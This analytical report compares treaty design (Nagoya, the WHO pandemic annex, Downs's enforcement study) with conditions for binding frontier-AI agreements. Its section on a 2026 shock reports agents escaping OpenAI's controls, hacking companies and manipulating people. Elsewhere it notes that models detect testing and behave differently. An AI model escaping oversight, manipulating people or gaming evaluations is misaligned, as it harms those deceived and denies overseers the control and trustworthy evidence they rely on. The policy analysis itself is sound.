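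Under the Nagoya Protocol, a company that uses plants, animals or microbes in research must get consent from the country that provides them and agree on how to share any benefits. The company's own government must check that it did so. But a company that can download a genetic sequence may never need the physical sample, and the parties have long disputed whether the protocol covers such data. In 2024 the convention's COP set up a fund that companies using the data can choose to pay into.

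Neither protocol limits the clearing of forests and other habitats, which is the main cause of species loss on land. The parties have relied on non-binding targets for that. They set twenty in 2010 and, according to the convention's own assessment, had fully met none by 2020. They agreed on binding duties where one country wanted something specific from another, such as control over imported seeds or a share of a company's profits. A duty to stop clearing land would mostly have restricted what each government allowed at home.

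### The Pandemic Agreement: the hard part before signature

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but no country can sign it yet. It opens for signature only after WHO's assembly adopts an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (WHO 2025, Article 31, as reproduced in a University of Tokyo database). It enters into force thirty days after the sixtieth ratification.

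Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return manufacturers would provide part of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. The agreement already sets the share for participating manufacturers at 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic, with at least half of that donated.

Delaying signature gives developing countries leverage. If the treaty had taken effect first, industrialised countries would have had the general duties on disease surveillance they wanted and less reason to concede anything on vaccines. But a dispute over the annex now also holds up every other duty in the agreement.

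Negotiators were supposed to finish the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement by May 2026, but on 22 May the World Health Assembly gave them another year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). Nine rounds of talks had produced no agreement by mid-November, and three more will follow between January and March (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits. Governments still aim to have the annex ready for the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

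The African countries' proposal would keep samples and raw data with national or regional institutions and require manufacturers to sign binding contracts before getting access. The EU's competing design would build on existing laboratories and databases and make it easier to take part. More than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow it down and burden small companies, Buder reports.

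Much depends on whether manufacturers can get what they need elsewhere, since few will sign a costly contract if they can. Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That is a fair point about trust between governments, but it does not give a company that already has the sequence a reason to pay.

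If the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes 21 months, the agreement would enter into force in early 2029, nearly four years after its adoption. The tobacco convention took 21 months, and it needed only forty ratifications. Making states settle the hard part first has not been obviously faster than leaving it to a protocol, but it does prevent governments from ratifying the general duties and ignoring the exchange.

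### Downs's fifty environmental agreements

The political scientist George Downs tried to measure whether thin conventions lead to deeper cooperation. His theory is that a promise needs a penalty when a state would gain by breaking it, and that the penalty has to grow with the gain. Rules that only coordinate, such as procedures for emergencies at sea, need no penalty because nobody gains by ignoring them. If this is right, treaties that demand costly changes should have stronger enforcement.

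*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) covers fifty multilateral environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, a sanctioning procedure, fines or enforcement in national law. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

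They then looked at how the agreements had started. Fourteen had all four features of a design that Downs calls "transformational", because its advocates expect it to transform what states want:

- membership open to all or nearly all relevant states
- soft initial commitments, with few or no targets or timetables
- decisions by unanimity or something close to it
- negotiation instead of penalties when a party falls short

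Seven other agreements started with a smaller group of committed states and much stronger enforcement, and admitted more members later. The median small, strict agreement was 53 per cent deeper than the median broad, soft one, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for the number of members. Nearly a third of the broad, soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. Membership of the small, strict agreements grew by 308 per cent on average, so early enforcement did not keep later members away.

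Many framework conventions share some of these four features, especially the soft initial commitments, but they need not have all four, and a treaty can have all four without anybody planning a protocol. The tobacco convention was open to every country but contained firm deadlines. The ozone convention was soft, but the Montreal Protocol began with about two dozen signatories, exact limits and trade restrictions, so it looks more like one of the small, strict agreements. Downs's results are therefore stronger evidence against treaties that stay broad, soft and consensual than against soft conventions whose willing members soon add a strict protocol.

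### Problems with the comparison

Downs calls his depth scale crude and advises readers to treat the data with "a healthy dose of skepticism". The scale measures how much behaviour changed after states signed, using published accounts of each agreement's impact, so changes that would have happened without the agreement could count as depth. The 1985 sulphur protocol might well score highly because emissions fell by more than half, even though Ringquist and Kostadinova found no effect from the protocol.

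States also design their own agreements. Governments that already intend to cut pollution have little to fear from penalties, while those that disagree tend to settle for soft language. The small, strict agreements may have been deeper because their members were more willing, and those members might have done as much without enforcement.

The two groups contain only fourteen and seven agreements, so a few unusual cases could change the result. The growth figure also favours treaties that started small. A treaty that goes from five members to twenty has grown by 300 per cent, whereas one that nearly every state joined at the start can hardly grow.

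Downs gives other evidence that enforcement matters. Eleven international fisheries commissions issued ambitious but weakly enforced agreements, which had serious compliance problems. In the 1990s, governments made deeper cuts to trade barriers and at the same time ended the losing side's power to veto a ruling in a trade dispute. The negotiating record suggests that they would not have agreed to one without the other. But Downs does not always recommend starting with a small group of states. If the states left out are the ones causing the danger, as can happen in security treaties, an agreement among the rest may achieve very little.

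### Can taking part change what governments want?

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. More often the text is unclear, the government lacks money or trained officials, or its economy takes time to change. Penalties fix none of these problems, so they recommended technical and financial help, better ways of resolving disputes, and above all openness about what each party is doing. Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope went further in a 1997 article on shared rivers and lakes, arguing that strong enforcement discourages states from joining and makes discussion adversarial, while a soft start builds the confidence a regime needs. On this view, governments that keep meeting and sharing information gradually come to want more cooperation.

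Europe's air pollution treaties are good evidence for the Chayeses' view. Governments from both Cold War blocs started with almost no duties, paid for common measurements, and fifteen years later used scientists' estimates of critical loads to help set binding targets. The parties to the ozone treaty combined foreign aid with export restrictions in dealing with Russia, which fits the Chayeses' view only in part.

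Downs replies that sanctions may be rare only because the threat of them works. He also argues that treaty language is often vague because negotiators could not agree, so asking them to clarify it later reopens the same dispute, and that governments also get information from outside a treaty, through the press and campaign groups. Downs thinks that prices and technology change governments' positions more than discussion does. For example, an oil-drilling treaty for the North Sea could ban oil-based drilling fluids once companies had developed water-based ones.

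The air pollution case partly supports both sides. West Germany changed its mind because its own forests were damaged, and cheap gas made Britain's later target much easier to accept. Joint science seems to have influenced how governments wrote their commitments more than whether they were willing to make any. That still matters, because willing governments need a way to divide up the work.

Downs returned to the argument in a 2000 article with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom. They asked whether the transformational design was a "triumph of hope or experience" and found little support for the idea that broad, soft agreements reliably deepen.

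### Does a wider membership mean weaker duties?

Downs's advice to start small assumes that reluctant members hold the others back. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that this assumption follows from a model in which every member must adopt the same policy. If the treaty can set a different level of commitment for each member, admitting a reluctant state need not weaken the others' commitments.

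Suppose five states with equal emissions are willing to cut them by 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and a treaty needs the agreement of all its members.

| Treaty | Cut by each member | Cut in the five states' total |
|---|---|---|
| All five, one common cut | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| The three most willing, one common cut | 30 per cent | 18 per cent |
| All five, separate cuts | 10 to 50 per cent | 30 per cent |

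With a common cut, leaving out the two most reluctant states improves the result. With separate cuts, leaving them out only loses their contribution.

Setting a separate target for each state also has drawbacks. The example assumes everyone knows how much each state will accept, but real governments have a reason to understate it. Targets can also be too generous, which is how Kyoto produced surplus emission allowances, known as "hot air". And some duties cannot vary much between countries. A weapons ban, for example, is hard to apply at 30 per cent in one army and 50 per cent in another.

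Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2013) tested the supposed trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but those with monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Promises of financial or technical help raised participation substantially, as the Multilateral Fund did on ozone, and procedures for settling disputes tended to raise it too. The enforcement result weakens Brunnée and Toope's claim that such provisions deter states from joining, though governments may not be deterred by provisions they doubt anyone will use.

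The depth of an agreement may also depend on whether it is a group's first or a follow-up. *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* (Chacha and Nussipov) argues that large groups reach shallower trade deals at first because their members want different things, but that this handicap should disappear in follow-up agreements. If the same holds for other subjects, a large group could start with a thin agreement and deepen it later. However, trade partners can withhold benefits from one another more easily than governments protecting the ozone layer or the climate can.

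### What studies of treaty effects find

In a 2022 review of treaties of all kinds, a team led by Steven Hoffman, who also led the 2019 study of the tobacco convention, found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Only those on trade and finance consistently succeeded. As Hoffman explained for Democracy Without Borders, a group that promotes global democracy, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, then combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones.

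Of the design features governments could change, only enforcement showed potential to make other treaties work better, so Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. But the review also found signs that successful treaties work more through socialisation and shared norms than through slower legal processes. This partly supports Brunnée and Toope's account of how treaties influence governments, although they advised against strong enforcement.

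The success of trade treaties may owe as much to their subject as to their design. A country that breaks a trade deal can lose access to particular markets, and exporters at home will press it to comply. Adding a penalty clause to an environmental or human rights treaty does not by itself create either pressure.

The review does not separate treaties that started thin from those that were detailed from the start. Many of the studies behind it also compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, which can miss effects shared by both groups. For instance, when the Montreal Protocol's limits made CFC substitutes cheaper, countries outside the protocol could buy them too, so comparing members with those countries would understate what the protocol achieved.

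## Conditions set by the problem: which ones frontier AI shares

States turned some thin treaties into binding obligations faster than others, and much of the difference came from the problems the treaties addressed. Six features of a problem seem to have helped. They are a rough guide, drawn from a handful of cases, mainly ozone, and no single feature is decisive. Whether frontier AI shares a feature often depends on which duty governments have in mind. Safeguards, such as testing models and reporting incidents, are much easier to agree on than limits to how fast developers make models more capable.

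### Whether a leading state gains by acting alone

By the estimates Sunstein used, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if every other country had refused.

A country benefits from making its own AI companies careful, because a model that escapes its developer's control can do damage at home as well as abroad. The two leading governments, the United States and China, have each taken steps on their own. In September 2026 six American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, but the White House is considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). In the same month China published the third version of its AI safety framework, which names loss of control as a risk.

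Limits are harder to justify when a country adopts them alone, because they protect it only from its own developers. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would hit both countries. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. If the United States eliminated the risk from its own developers, it would still face the 5 per cent risk from Chinese ones. It would get about half the protection and bear the whole burden, which could still be worthwhile if the disaster were bad enough. But customers and engineers might move to Chinese companies, which could then go faster and take more risks.

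No government has published an estimate of these costs and benefits like the Environmental Protection Agency's for ozone. The American government assumes restraint is expensive. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of the Biden administration's AI policies among the president's achievements, along with an order against the "costly compliance regime" created by differing state laws.

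This condition is partly shared. It holds for many safeguards, but neither leading government believes that it holds for limits.

### How concentrated production is

The Montreal Protocol could begin with about two dozen signatories because they included most of the major polluters.

Frontier AI is more concentrated than CFC production was, when DuPont had only about a quarter of the market. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Developers link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips into clusters that use as much electricity as a city. Perhaps a dozen companies can train a model close to the frontier, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments could cover almost all frontier training.

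But no given level of capability stays concentrated for long. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and no government can recall it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated the gap at about a year, but it used a different method, so the real change may be smaller. China has made open models part of its diplomacy, and in September 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, urged other countries to promote them, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

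Training a model to a given level of performance also gets cheaper. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that the computation this takes for language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The table applies the central estimate to a training run whose computing costs $1 billion today, and ignores any fall in chip prices.

| Years from now | Halvings | Cost of matching today's model |
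|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1 billion |
| 2 | 3 | $125 million |
| 4 | 6 | $16 million |

Unlike the cost of a CFC factory, the cost of building an AI model with a given ability falls sixtyfold every four years. An agreement among the leading developers could delay the first model with a particular dangerous ability, but once that model existed, many others could build one within a few years at most, or sooner if somebody published the weights.

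This condition is shared for the newest models, though it weakens quickly for any model once it is a year or two old.

### What AI companies stand to gain

DuPont backed international limits on CFCs when it was working on substitutes and probably expected American regulation anyway.

AI companies' leaders have used stronger language than DuPont ever did. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in models' capabilities (Amodei, 2026). On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed badly. He asked governments to keep AI from building biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the same meeting for international standards and fast incident reports over secure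 channels, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law for frontier AI with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors
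- control over the general pace of development

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which suggests how little one company can do. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

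Not everyone trusts these appeals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. His newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank regulators, and Karpf replies that banks listen to regulators because the government can punish them. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model within about a week of calling for a slower pace. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse him of seeking rules that would favour his own company (regulatory capture).

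Karpf is right about penalties, which is a good argument for law over voluntary promises. The doubts about companies' motives matter less than they seem to, since DuPont was also self-interested and its support still helped. It matters more whether binding rules would be profitable for the companies. Common safeguards might be, because they would stop a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. They would also place a greater burden on rivals that publish their model weights, since no evaluator can monitor a model that strangers run on their own machines.

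AI companies would find limits on capability harder to accept, because they have no substitute to sell. DuPont could stop making a CFC and offer the same customer a replacement. A safer frontier model is not a replacement in that sense, because its developer still needs the next model to be more capable to earn back what it spent. Chipmakers would also lose sales. There is little sign of Chinese companies asking for limits either. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of the Chinese debate, reports that Chinese laboratory heads talk openly about recursive self-improvement, and that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

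The condition is partly shared. Some powerful companies would gain from common safeguards, but none has a substitute that would make limits profitable.

### Whether anyone can measure and check it

The Montreal Protocol limits tonnes of listed chemicals, and scientists can partly check governments' reports by sampling the air.

The closest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends on the number of chips, their speed, the share of their capacity in use and the length of the training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity, does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ in about 29 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips and their electricity use could estimate whether a site was capable of such a run. Legislators already use compute thresholds.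 The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier developers applies to those that train models with more than 10²⁶.

But an operation is a much worse unit than a tonne. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it, now or in ten years. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in December 2026 will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in December 2028, far below a threshold that was meant to cover it. Governments could lower the threshold regularly, much as the ozone parties tightened their limits by adjustment, but each reduction would cover more companies, including many doing nothing dangerous. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each question, and neither counts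 towards a threshold on the original training run.

Capability thresholds avoid this because they are based on what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, which is what governments care about. But test results depend on how hard the testers try, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and behave differently. A test can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Amodei asked the Security Council to work out how to verify what models can do, which no one can yet do in a way that rivals would trust.

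Research on verification has produced plausible designs but little working equipment. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training run. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. The equipment would also have to satisfy inspectors without revealing commercial or military secrets.

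Nothing like air sampling exists for AI. Satellite images can show a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power use, but they can't show whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access, which may help people learn how inspection could work, but that access depends on the company's consent.

Frontier AI partly shares the condition that the problem can be measured. Governments could learn to measure compute if they paid for the equipment, but compute is only a rough guide to danger, and nobody can reliably measure the danger itself.

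### Whether governments share a finding and have had a shock

The Antarctic ozone hole and a shared finding of wider losses helped governments agree first to halve CFC use and then to end it.

AI had its shock in the summer of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, gives this timeline. In May, agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of OpenAI's internal controls and reached the internet. In July they began hacking other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people instead. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August METR, an independent evaluation group, found that it was worse than the first announcements had implied. The post is not a neutral source, since the book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone,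 but OpenAI and Hugging Face, one of the companies attacked, have published their own accounts.

Governments appeared to respond within weeks. At the Security Council in September, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", ABC News reported. That week the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

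Governments lack an agreed scientific finding. The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest equivalent to the ozone assessments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and some thirty countries nominate experts to it. Its first edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible and others thought it likely. The second appeared in February 2026, before the summer's incidents. The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and approved the forty members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

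President Trump called AI safety concerns a "hoax" in September 2026 (TechSpot, *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*, 2026). Two months later *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI (青原, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, that AI could threaten human survival, and that no country can handle such risks alone. jacquesthibs quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, but notes that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

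The missing finding does not necessarily rule out binding obligations. States adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists had explained the ozone hole, though governments did not dispute the measurements. On AI, people who agree on the facts of the summer's incidents still disagree about whether those incidents were early signs of something catastrophic or security failures that ordinary engineering can fix.

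The condition is partly shared, because governments have had the event but do not agree on what it means.

### Whether others' restraint rewards the state that stays out

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked partly because they kept outsiders from taking over the markets that members gave up.

A state that stays out of an AI treaty could gain far more than extra refrigerator sales. In the earlier example of ten identical states, an outsider loses 0.5 for every member, and the gain from joining is −2 + 0.5*k* when *k* other states have joined. Suppose an outsider also gains 0.6 from each member's restraint, because it attracts customers and engineers and gains a military advantage. The gain from joining becomes −2 + 0.5*k* − 0.6*k*, or −2 − 0.1*k*.

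| Other states already in (*k*) | Payoff outside | Payoff inside | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 2 | −2.4 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 7 | −2.9 |

The gain is negative for every *k* and becomes more negative as the treaty grows, so the last state has the strongest reason to refuse. There is no tipping point, so an entry threshold doesn't help either. Yet all ten states would be better off in a full treaty than with no treaty.

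A heavier penalty could restore the tipping point. If an outsider lost 1 for every member instead of 0.5, the gain from joining would be −2 + 0.4*k*, which is positive once six others have joined. The obvious penalty is to withhold advanced chips, but the United States already restricts their sale to China, so the threat adds less than it would have a few years ago. The United States could instead offer to relax the controls if China joined. Amodei wants American coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which would rule that bargain out. The *Qiushi* essay by 青原 lists unilateral export controls among the things that have damaged trust between major powers.

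A model with ten identical states also fits frontier AI poorly, because the field has two leaders and nearly all of the reward would come from one rival's restraint. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, a group that promotes international talks, says that if one side chooses to stay unconstrained, the others have little motive to slow down on their own.

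But a lead is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds. Suppose the outsider gains 0.6 per member if it keeps control of its AI and loses 3 per member if it does not. At a one in six chance of losing control, the expected reward is 0.6 × 5/6 − 3 × 1/6, which is zero. The gain from joining goes back to −2 + 0.5*k*, so the original tipping point returns. Miailhe cites a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, which he attributes to Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's founders, and a risk that high would be more than enough to cancel the reward. The size of the loss is invented, but the example shows that restraint can make sense even if governments think disaster unlikely.

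Governments would also have to fear their own AI, not just their rivals'. A government that trusts its own companies and thinks the other side is reckless has a reason to develop AI faster. Amodei argues against a pause partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

Both governments' official positions suggest they still value the lead in AI. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation spoke of "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead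 of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He repeated his opposition to global rules at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

China sounds more cooperative. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to work together on safety and keep AI under human control. But jacquesthibs observes that even the *Qiushi* essay does not call for slowing down. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks China has "absolutely no intention" of missing another industrial revolution after the humiliation that followed the last one (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thinks it is too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money companies have at stake.

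The two governments have agreed on a few things that don't require either to give up its lead. In September they set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits as well as the incident channel (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at that summit, though analysts valued the working groups. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

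Frontier AI does not share this condition. This is the most serious gap, because the two states with the most to gain from staying out of a treaty that limits AI are also the two whose participation it would need.

### Which verdicts could change soon

| Condition | Verdict for frontier AI | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading states gain by acting alone | Partly shared | More harm at home from a country's own models |
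| Production is concentrated | Shared for the newest models | Cheaper training, or published weights closer to the frontier |
| Powerful firms gain from rules or have a substitute | Partly shared | Law that makes safeguards compulsory in the largest market |
| The controlled thing can be measured and checked | Partly shared | Working verification equipment that both rivals have tested |
| Governments share a finding and have had a shock | Partly shared | A joint assessment of the 2026 incidents, or a worse incident |
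| Others' restraint does not reward outsiders | Not shared | Leaders who fear losing control of their own AI |

Of these conditions, the verdict on a shared finding could change fastest. Trump went from talking of a "hoax" to talking of "joint guardrails" in about two months, and Britain has promised to put AI at the centre of the G20's work when it leads the group in 2027. The US-China dialogue gives the two governments a place to compare evidence on incidents, if they choose to. A worse incident could move them towards a shared finding within weeks, though it might also persuade each that the other is the danger.

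Companies' incentives could shift nearly as quickly if the White House turns its accord into law, because American developers would then have the same reason DuPont had to want foreign rivals under the same rules. Verification will probably take years to develop, since engineers have to build the devices and hostile experts have to try to defeat them. AI development is likely to become less concentrated, which would make a treaty harder to achieve. As training becomes cheaper, more developers can reach a given capability, and an agreement has to cover more of them to have the same effect.

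## Conditions set by treaty drafting: AI conventions in force and proposed

Negotiators can't change how concentrated frontier AI is, or how much the United States and China value their lead in it. They can choose what a treaty contains, and the earlier treaties point to seven features that help states add binding duties or keep them in place:

- a mandate to negotiate a protocol by a set date, like the one the climate parties adopted in Berlin
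- a way to tighten limits without new ratification, like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments
- a decision rule that no single state can veto, which the convention on conventional weapons lacks
- market access that depends on membership, like Montreal's restrictions on trade with outsiders
- payments or shared benefits, like those that helped bring India and China into the Montreal Protocol
- an entry threshold that includes the main producers, so that early members do not act alone
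- a cost of leaving, which Kyoto lacked when Canada withdrew

Some of these features conflict with each other. Suppose the United States had 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 20 per cent. A treaty that took effect once its members had two thirds of the total would need the United States but not China. A threshold of 85 per cent would require both, but it would also let either one block the treaty alone, as Russia could with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States refused to ratify it. Majority voting can also discourage membership, because a government that expects to be outvoted may decide not to join.

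### The Council of Europe's convention

No treaty devoted to AI is in force as of December 2026. The closest is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The organisation has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. According to a Council of Europe summary, its members negotiated the text with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries. China did not take part in the negotiations.

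The convention's purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under the treaty text from the Council of Europe (2024), each party must:

- protect privacy, equality and transparency where public bodies use AI
- give people enough information to contest an AI decision that significantly affects their rights, and somewhere to complain
- assess and reduce risks, and require testing before first use "where appropriate"
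- give an independent body at home the job of overseeing compliance
- report to the other parties within two years of joining

A party must also consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or moratorium, but it makes that judgement alone.

Much of what matters for frontier AI is outside these duties. The convention excludes national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet made available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights.

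For private companies that are not acting for the state, each party chooses between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures", and can change its choice at any time. Norway chose to apply the duties and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU will apply the duties through its existing AI Act. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover companies and public bodies equally.

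Suppose a company trains a model that can help design a pathogen, and so far only its own researchers have tested it. The government might treat the work as exempt research. If the exemption didn't apply, a government that had chosen other measures could argue that its existing criminal law was enough. If the army ran the model, the convention would not apply.

Villalobos and Maas add that most of the duties repeat what international law already required. Ratification probably changes very little for the EU, because the AI Act was already law. A country with no AI legislation might have to do more, such as setting up an oversight body and a complaints procedure. The drafters set out to protect people's rights, not to control the most capable models.

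The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, and a further waiting period of at least three months. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Even if four more countries had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before February 2027.

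The threshold for entry into force is based on the number of ratifications, regardless of how much AI the parties produce. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Iceland could bring the convention into force by ratifying it alongside the EU, even if the United States did not ratify.

China would find it hard to join later. A country that took no part in the negotiations needs an invitation, and every existing party must consent. Villalobos and Maas compare this to the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which India has declined to join partly because it had no say in the text.

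The preamble allows "further instruments" on specific issues, and the parties' regular meetings may consider them. A protocol on frontier models is therefore legally possible, but the parties have no obligation or deadline to negotiate one. Amending the convention itself requires every party's acceptance. Leaving is much easier. A party can give notice at any time and is out after three to four months, whereas the ozone convention binds a new party for at least five years.

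### Two designs for a treaty on advanced AI

A more ambitious plan came from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposed a broad convention with an early protocol on safety, because a catastrophe might be only a few years away and every country has an interest in avoiding one. The convention would state the aims and create a conference of the parties. Up to nine protocols could follow, on subjects such as sharing AI's benefits, military use and the concentration of power.

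The safety protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the world.

| Assessed risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common international restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safety measures improve |

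A political council would decide how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission would estimate how much risk a system poses. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that nuclear plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Suppose the council adopted that figure as its ceiling for an AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates for a planned model ranged from one in a million to one in 2,000. Under the proposal, regulators would rely on the most cautious reasonable estimate, here one in 2,000, and would prohibit the model. Its developer would then have a reason to pay for better evidence.

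This rule depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Experts disagree so widely about loss of control that the most cautious estimate would decide nearly every case, and governments would argue about whose estimates to count.

The council could also amend the protocol and change the risk tiers, which would be valuable because AI training costs fall so quickly. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not specify a voting rule or whether a change would bind a state that opposed it. If the council needed consensus, the United States or China could block every new restriction. They also set no entry threshold, but suggest that a core group could start and that the rules should later cover everyone. If AI advanced faster than the means to control it, members would have to keep outsiders from getting the computing power for dangerous models. This would work like a trade restriction, but on a model's inputs.

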